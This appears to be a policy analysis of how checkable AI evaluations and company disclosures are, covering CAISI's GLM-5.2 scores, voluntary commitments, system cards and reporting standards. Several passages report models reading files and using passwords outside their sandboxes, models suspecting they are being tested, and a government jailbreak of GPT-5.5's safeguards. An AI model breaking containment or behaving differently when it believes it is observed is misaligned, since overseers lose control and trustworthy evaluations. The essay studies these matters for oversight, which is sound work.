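| PUMaC 2024 | Solve contest mathematics | 55 problems | Yes | 95.5 ± 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 58 problems | Yes | 97.8 ± 1.0 |

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that neither compression nor a setup error had degraded the model's performance. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and disclosed that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

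The agent tests ran on UK AISI's Inspect software. The model could use up to a million weighted tokens on each CTF-Archive or PortBench task and half that on SWE-bench Verified. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and CAISI gave more weight to those the model wrote. The limit on ExploitBench was 300 messages per task.

For the capability tests, CAISI had the system-level safeguards (filters and other protections around a model) turned off for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models could still refuse requests because of their training, so the scores may understate what someone could do after also removing that training. CAISI turned the filters back on when it tested the safeguards of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

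To reach an overall ranking, CAISI used item response theory, the method behind its estimate for V4 Pro, in which a model of ability θ*ᵢ* solves a task of difficulty δ*ⱼ* with probability σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*). A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results. In the basic version of the method, the best estimate of a model's ability makes the expected number of successes equal the actual number:

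Σ*ⱼ* σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*) = the number of tasks that model *i* solved.

Two models that solve the same number of tasks from the same set therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one solves the ten easiest and the other the ten hardest. The second result should make an evaluator suspicious, since the model may have refused the easy tasks, but the overall estimate would not reveal this pattern.

CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and fitted a separate scale for hacking. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking.

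### Reading and recomputing CAISI's scores

A reader can check some of these conclusions using only the report. For example, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and the scores support that wording. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks with scores for both, but seven of the eight differences are small compared with their margins of error. The exception is CTF-Archive, where CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the puzzles.

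The comparison with Opus 4.6 is harder to check. The score table includes neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.2, so readers have to rely on charts of estimated ability. They can't refit those estimates because the report doesn't give the results of all 35 models on each task.

The ± figures are standard errors. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI used 95 percent intervals, which are about twice as wide, in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. A reader who compares the two ExploitBench charts without reading the captions could easily conclude that the later results were less precise.

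An outsider can work out some of the missing numbers. GLM-5.2's score of 39.3 percent on CTF-Archive corresponds to 112 of the 285 puzzles. If the model attempted each puzzle once, the standard error would be √(0.393 × 0.607/285), or 2.9 percentage points, which matches the reported figure.

By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 solved 201 puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 187. Whether chance could explain that lead of 14 depends on which puzzles each model solved. If GPT-5.5 solved every puzzle that Mythos Preview did and 14 more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally able models would split 14 puzzles that unevenly only about once in 8,000 times. If instead GPT-5.5 alone solved 51 puzzles and Mythos Preview alone solved 37, equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The report does not give results for each puzzle, so an outsider can't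 tell which case is closer to the truth.

An outsider can infer the undisclosed number of attempts per problem from the mathematics scores. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on OTIS-AIME, which is impossible with one attempt at each of the 30 problems, because 29 right answers would give 96.7 percent and 30 would give 100. All five models' scores fit seven attempts at each problem, in which case GLM-5.2 would have got 207 of 210 right.

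The standard error of 0.8 is also consistent with 210 independent attempts. But a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. If GLM-5.2's three wrong answers all came from one problem, a standard error that accounted for this would be about 1.4. GPT-5.5's perfect score has a standard error of 0.0, but its true accuracy could still be below 100 percent. Even if all 210 attempts were independent, the Wilson interval would extend down to 98 percent.

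This issue matters more for ExploitBench, where a model can earn up to 16 flags for each of the 41 flaws as its attack becomes more powerful. The published scores and standard errors fit three attempts at all 656 flags, with each flag counted as an independent trial. But flags for the same flaw are closely related, because a model that can't make the program crash is unlikely to take control of it. To estimate how well GLM-5.2 would do on new flaws, a statistician would treat the 41 flaws as the sample. If the model's score varied between flaws with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 20/√41, or about 3.1, rather than 0.9.

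An error that size would put the order of GPT-5.5 (40.7 percent) and Opus 4.8 (38.1 percent) in serious doubt, but Mythos Preview would still be far ahead of GLM-5.2. These reconstructions of CAISI's attempts are inferred from rounded figures, and a sentence in the report could have made them unnecessary.

CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused in 10 ExploitBench tasks that tested its safeguards. This is good evidence that the model usually cooperates, but not that it always does, because zero refusals in 10 tasks are compatible with a refusal rate as high as 28 percent. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), a study of 15 models, notes that ten identical outcomes in its own tests still leave a wide interval for the true rate.

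### Rerunning the tests

An outsider can repeat much of CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 because the model's weights are open. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks are public, and CAISI described the model's format, the agent software and the token limits. The outsider would need powerful hardware, since the model has about 750 billion parameters, and would have to look up some details, such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. CAISI says it used the temperature Z.ai recommends but doesn't give the number.

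PortBench is private, as are CAISI's tests of safeguards and of resistance to hijacking, but other evaluators can still test the same claims with different tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and gave it three sets of hacking tests. UK AISI used 70 tasks of its own and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had named.

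This agreement is more persuasive than a second run of CAISI's tests would be, because a flaw in one set of tasks is unlikely to recur in the other. But on UK AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 performed more like the older Opus 4.5, and the lag behind closed models was seven months instead of about four, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. UK AISI gave this result less weight because it came from fewer scenarios. It also said its tests might slightly underestimate the open models, which it had not tuned for the tests.

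Later estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking also differ. NIST estimated about four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the model six to seven months behind closed ones. Both estimates could be right, since they use different collections of tests. A policymaker who saw only one would be too confident in it.

A model's refusal rate can depend on whether the requests state a malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the tasks that simply asked it to build an attack. Perhaps SaferAI's tasks sounded less malicious than those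 30 requests. Readers could not have seen this possible explanation in a report that gave only an overall refusal rate.

The closed models in CAISI's comparison are much harder to retest. The public version of GPT-5.5 has filters that were off in CAISI's tests, so if an outsider got a lower score, the filters might be the cause rather than the model. Mythos Preview was never on general sale. An outsider can therefore repeat the tests of GLM-5.2 but not those of the American models.

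Contracts can also hinder outside checks. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that let customers' software use their models through an interface called an API. Six had terms that could restrict independent benchmarking. Cohere banned it explicitly, while the other five banned uses that compete with their products, which a cautious researcher might think included benchmarking.

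Closed models also become unavailable. When *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked the 15 models it had tested by June 11, 2026, it found on August 17 that 10 were no longer available through the service it had used. The paper recommends treating the original outputs as the main record, because nobody may be able to produce them again. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that 41.6 percent of the model mentions it studied in biomedical papers referred to a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the biomedical paper's publication.

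### Is the tested model the deployed model?

Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can keep the files indefinitely, but CAISI gives no hash to confirm that they are the files it tested. The evaluation is less informative for customers of Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI warned that results there might differ, especially on safeguards.

Customers of closed models never have the model files. Seven of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one evaluated. Model names don't reliably identify a version. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. Anthropic came closest to making this check possible, because it names a fixed version of its model and says it evaluated that version. But some of its figures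 on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether a label that OpenAI supplies for this purpose could identify the system configuration behind each answer. For two months they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 labels. The model name with the fewest different labels, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37, and the one with the most returned 223.

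This shows that an auditor can't use the label to confirm that a model has stayed the same. It doesn't prove that the models' behavior changed, because a new label might reflect only different hardware or serving software. Separately, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that the errors of OpenAI models on a materials science task varied by 9 to 19 percent over 18 months.

A mismatch between the tested and released versions matters most when safety depends on filters that the developer can change quickly. After six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all the verified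 serious jailbreaks (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). The government's test was sound, but it described safeguards that were no longer in use.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe two possible remedies. A developer could run the model on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings used to produce it. Users could verify the signature without seeing the weights, but only if the developer agreed to install the system and ran it honestly. Alternatively, an outsider could send the model a fixed set of questions, record the pattern of answers, and repeat the questions later. This method needs no permission and can detect many accidental changes, but a developer who recognized the questions could train a new version to answer them as the old one did.

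Evaluations of unreleased closed models are the hardest for outsiders to check. Outsiders can't run the model before launch, and afterwards they get a version with filters and perhaps further training, so they may never have access to the version the government tested. They must rely on the agency's result and the developer's claim that the released model is the same. The agency could reduce this dependence by recording a hash of the tested weights and a description of the filters, then letting an auditor compare both with the released system.

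### A minimum list for a checkable result

Most published results omit information that these checks require. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For tests of agents, every combination lacked the evaluation's plan and limits.

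In 180 cases where a developer and a third party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while third parties supplied an average of 16.6 percent of them. The true gap could be smaller, because some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the database's software failed to capture. Even so, a reader who relies on public collections of scores will usually not find them.

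Outsiders can also rarely compare one party's result with another's, because 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a result from only one party. Where different organizations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of the groups. The study did not allow for chance variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but nobody can tell which without the evaluation settings.

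The list below combines what the four checks require with the advice in AI 800-3 and the international guide. It also covers a flaw that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), one of the formal reporting standards, identifies: some developers publish results only for models with their safeguards on.

| Fact to publish | In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
|---|---|
| The claim, what the tasks are meant to measure, and the rule for any threshold | Claims are clear; there is no threshold |
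| The exact model version, its host and a hash or similar identifier | Format and host, but no hash |
| The number and source of the tasks, and whether they are public | Mostly given; no size for PortBench |
| The attempts per task and the way the evaluator combined them | Mostly missing |
| The tools, prompts, token limits and other settings | Mostly given, some only as "developer-recommended" |
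| The settings the evaluator tried and rejected | Only the effect of the mathematics prompt |
| The state of the safeguards | Given in detail |
| The scoring method, and the accuracy of any AI grader | Method given, but not the graders' accuracy |
| The margin of error, and whether it covers new tasks or only new attempts | Type of margin given, but not what it covers |
| The result of every attempt at every task | Missing |

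CAISI's report is very good compared with most published evaluations. Its largest omission is the result of each attempt, which would take fairly little work to add because Inspect already records what a model does on each task. CAISI could do this even for a private test like PortBench by replacing the task names with numbers and publishing that a model passed, say, 60 percent of the checks on task 17. Outsiders could then recompute the averages and compare models task by task without learning what the tasks were. Someone might still infer a little about secret hacking tasks from the pattern of results, so an agency with classified tests might give these figures only to an auditor. It could still publish the number of attempts.

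## Do companies disclose what they promised?

Developers hold much of the information that outsiders need to check a test, and they can publish it without waiting for a government. Supporters of voluntary schemes hope that companies will do so after making a public promise. Leading AI companies have been making such promises since July 2023. Most now publish some test results, but few publish enough for anyone to check them, and many of the promises did not cover publication.

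### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to look for weaknesses, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect model weights from theft, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

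*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies, using only what the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

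The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple scored lowest with 13.3. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Scores on individual indicators varied even more.

| Indicator | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
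| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Has its models attacked for every type of risk in the commitments | 2 |
| Has a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations, though it had explicitly promised to report them publicly.

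Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 percent in its results section. The second figure is too high, because no company met all three indicators, and the average would be only 21 percent even if the other five companies had each met two. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34.4 percent and eight companies scored zero.

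The low score on rewards for finding flaws is fairly good evidence of inaction, but the low score on insider threats is very weak evidence of it. A company that offers a reward has to advertise it, because nobody can claim a reward they haven't heard of. But a company could run an excellent program against insider threats without disclosing it, so the true number of companies with such a program could be anywhere from 1 to 16. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything.

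The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got full marks automatically because they made no models that produce either. The other half averaged 83.9 percent.

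The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have published the same documents without making a promise to the White House. The evidence is nearly two years old, and Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

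Eight of the 20 signatories had not published the framework they promised, according to a count cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai, had published one. The count is about a year old, so some of the eight may have published since.

The count of 12 companies out of 20 is easier to interpret than the scores for 2023. The companies had promised to publish a document, so any company that published nothing broke its promise, whatever it was doing in private. But a company could also publish a framework and then ignore it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and argues that outsiders should check. So at most 12 companies had kept all their promises, assuming the count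 missed no framework.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A company can also disclose information it never promised to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model, its testing and its release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, partly with an AI agent.

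The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall since 2024 does not reliably measure how much less companies disclose. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised ones became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below the average.

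Some of the decline is probably real. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Under the same new indicators, Amazon lost 2 points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter scoring alone probably doesn't explain differences that large.

The results on testing are the most useful for judging voluntary reviews.

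| What the company discloses about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning its risk tests | 1 |
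| How far its training data overlaps with its tests | 0 |

Almost every company publishes capability scores, but far fewer publish the information an outsider would need to check them. None report how much their training data overlaps with the test data (last row). Without those figures, as with SWE-bench Verified, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers.

The two studies rank companies very differently. OpenAI did best on the White House commitments but was in the Index's middle group, which averaged 36 points. IBM scored exactly the average on the commitments but far above every other company in the Index. The Index requires much more detail, while Wang and colleagues often gave credit for any document showing that a company had taken a step. Both studies found that disclosure is patchy, but they share some authors and a similar method, so their agreement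 is somewhat weaker evidence than two fully independent findings would be.

### What system cards say about outside testing

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's testing and risks. For most people, it is the only account of what happened when outsiders tested the model before release. Four of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show how much these accounts can vary.

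In June, Anthropic summarized the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and mentioned METR's tests in one sentence, which described them as "consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion that the model was well below its human engineers at AI research and development. That sentence didn't include what METR had tested or how confident METR was. In July, Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 listed UK AISI's tests on simulated networks with five of Anthropic's own hacking tests. Anthropic then gave a single overall conclusion, so the summary doesn't show what UK AISI's tests contributed to it.

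The card for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, disclosed an incident from outside testing. Anthropic wrote that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. The summary does not name the partner or quote its view of the severity.

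By November, METR could give its assessment in its own words. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card passage where METR judges the new model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with verifiable results. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development at Anthropic.

The table compares these accounts with what is known about OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI entry comes from a British government statement, and the Google entry is from the Index and covers a 2025 model. Both are weaker evidence about those companies' current system cards than the Anthropic entries are about Anthropic's.

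| Model | Outside testers | Access | Reported finding | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | METR | Not in the card's summary | Consistent with Anthropic's view that the model is well below its engineers | Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's Opus 5 (July 2026) | UK AISI | Tests on simulated networks | Better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, according to all the tests together | Anthropic's |
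| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | An unnamed partner | Not in the card's summary | The model read files outside its sandbox | Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design | METR tested an early version | A substantial step above Fable 5.1, but unlikely to automate AI research fully | METR's own words |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | Before public release | None in the statement | The British government's |
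| Google's Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google did not name any it had hired | Not known | Not known | None |

In the Index, Google's Gemini 2.5 earned one of the five points for disclosure about risks, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 earned three each. Google has released newer models since, and its practice may have changed.

A tester's findings can still depend on what the company tells it. METR's case for a substantial step relied partly on information from Anthropic, including that the model solved "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz concluded that METR did not get to run many tests. METR had also worked with an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. This makes METR's reassurance somewhat stronger, because METR thought even the early version was unlikely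 to automate that research.

Readers could also compare Anthropic's conclusions with METR's independent publications. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it did not believe using the model internally doubled its pace of progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

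METR's estimate referred to a newer internal model, so both statements could be true. But Mowshowitz objected that a best estimate of 1.88, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, could not rule out a factor of 2. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing for its planned public share sale, the day after the launch, and stated there that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Someone who had read only the system card would have had a different impression.

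Voluntary access can also stop without explanation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give UK AISI the model before its September release, although it gave access to similar American organizations. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, and it did not respond to ITPro's request for comment. British officials worried about growing protectionism among American companies.

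The company may have been cautious about foreign access after the export controls in June, or it may have run out of time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) shows that the institute was testing Anthropic's models again by November, so a permanent ban on sharing models with the British is an unlikely explanation.

Readers depend less on system cards when testers publish their own results, as the UK AI Security Institute did for an earlier Anthropic model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Publishing separately let the institute decide what to emphasize, which it could not do in a company's summary.

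### The posts of September 2025

The best evidence that voluntary reviews can produce useful disclosure is two blog posts, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, published in September 2025. Each describes the company's work with CAISI, in partnership with UK AISI, to find security problems in its systems, and what the company changed as a result. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the posts describe "concrete security improvements".

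The posts were more useful than a statement that a government had tested a model, because readers learned that the reviews had found real problems and that the companies had acted on them. Other developers could look for similar weaknesses in their own products. NIST also publicly confirmed that the improvements had come from CAISI's work, so readers did not have to rely entirely on the companies' word. The posts also partly made up for the lack of CAISI reports on American models.

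NIST's notice does not list the flaws or give their number. It refers readers to the companies' websites, so each company controlled the detailed account. An outsider could not tell whether a company's posts covered every serious problem or only the ones it had solved.

Companies also have a reason to write about a flaw after fixing it, since they can then show that they take security seriously. Anthropic's sandbox tests, which covered more than 1,800 scenarios, similarly make its newer model look good by comparison with the older one. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

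Companies also disclose unflattering facts. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. It disclosed this unsolved problem on the day it launched the models. The posts show that a willing company can publish findings from a voluntary review without obvious harm. They are much weaker evidence about what a company would publish if a review found something it could not fix.

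### Why companies leave gaps

Companies' silence has several possible causes, and the two scoring studies provide some evidence for choosing between them.

Security justifies withholding some details of how a company protects its model weights, but not all information about it. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security in the White House study. In the Index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues say that the Index prompted some of these disclosures. Companies can also be open about what they leave out. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to its approach to redaction.

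Contracts may explain a few of the gaps. As Wang and colleagues note, a company may have no right to publish information it shares with a government or another company. But on some of the Index's indicators, a company could generally earn the point by explaining that a contract prevented disclosure, so contracts don't easily explain low scores there. Contracts probably restrict testers more than developers. OpenAI, for example, could have published the information it cut from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

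Unclear promises are a more serious problem. In 2023 the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean anything from a veto over launches to better facilities. The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company that never built one could argue that it had not yet promised anything. Even the researchers scoring the companies initially disagreed on about 24 percent of the White House indicators, compared with 11 percent in the Index, which defined its indicators more precisely.

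Eight of the 20 companies had not kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework, even though it was easy to understand. Clearer wording would make broken promises easier to spot but would not give companies a reason to keep them.

Weak incentives best explain the overall pattern. Of the 13 companies, 12 publish capability scores but only four publish risk results at release. High capability scores help sell a model, while a report on its dangers could help someone sue the company. Secrecy about training data also fits this explanation, because several developers face copyright lawsuits. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

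The companies' response to their first scores also points to incentives. After the researchers sent them the scores, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of nearly 10 points. Some of the increase came from clearing up misunderstandings, but companies evidently had more to say once the researchers were about to publish a ranking. Only seven companies agreed to submit reports, though, down from 14 the year before. One that refused said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell mainly to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

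IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list, but other companies may have more to lose by doing so. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and developers of much larger models may have more valuable secrets. The Index found that the developers whose models probably used the most computing power were the least open about it. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable excuse for withholding the details of how a company trains its models, but a much weaker one for leaving out the name of an outside tester or the number of attempts at a task.

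Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the White House knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. President Biden followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Wang and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy, in which companies report what they have done to meet each part of a commitment, for example six months after making it. The Accord of September 2026 does not require such a report.

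## Disclosure standards compared

A company that promises to report on its models can decide what goes into the report. A disclosure standard specifies the contents in advance, so readers can tell what is missing. Existing technical standards describe a good evaluation report in detail, but nobody has to follow them. Disclosure laws carry penalties, but they leave much of the content to the company and require some of the most useful information to go to an authority instead of the public.

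Nearly all these standards place duties on developers or outside evaluators, so they are a poor fit for the August framework, where the government does the testing and holds the confidential information.

### Reporting on chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and elsewhere published version 1 in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so only 22 would apply to a test that an AI model grades and that has no human baseline.

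A company earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. On thresholds, it earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and state whether it chose them before or after the test. In the standard's example, a score below 60 percent on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because novices score about 60 percent. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so more tests are needed.

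Under STREAM, a company can also withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and that body adds a statement about it to the company's report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a similar position in a piece that UK AISI summarizes, arguing for maximum transparency except about hazardous datasets and jailbreaking methods.

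The standard covers only reporting, so a company could get a full score by perfectly describing a useless test. A low score has no consequence beyond embarrassment, although outsiders can score a report without the company's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard's checklist, but all three developers had published their reports before the checklist existed.

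### Rules for outside evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the relationship between evaluators and the companies they test by setting minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, dated December 4, 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and AVERI among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

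*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns them, but the standard does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

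The gap on job offers looks the most serious, because a company could offer an evaluator a much better salary halfway through a test. A cooling-off period would easily close this gap. Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access is harder to answer, because no disclosure rule can stop evaluators from wanting another invitation.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies, set out in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.

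Some existing arrangements would probably fail these conditions. Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products, which looks like other significant business. OpenAI's right to redact METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

Readers often cannot tell whether an evaluator met the conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which used AEF-1 to study 12 evaluation projects, had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret. It also found that the standard fits some projects imperfectly, since the Forum designed it for third-party tests of developers' systems. Because the standard has no penalties, publishing the contract's main terms would help readers more than a bare claim of compliance.

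### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

CAISI has written its own voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. NIST does not appear to have finished the guidance, and NAAIMES still linked to the initial draft in July.

AI 800-2 covers every stage of a test, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. It recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure, give a margin of error, and avoid drawing conclusions beyond what the benchmark covers. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI considers whether to allow internet access during a test an especially consequential choice, since a model might look up the answers.

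Practice 3.2, the most useful part on disclosure, recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The word "consider" makes this weak, because an evaluator who thought about publishing the result of each task and decided against it would still have followed the advice. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, published six months after the draft, left out the result of each task.

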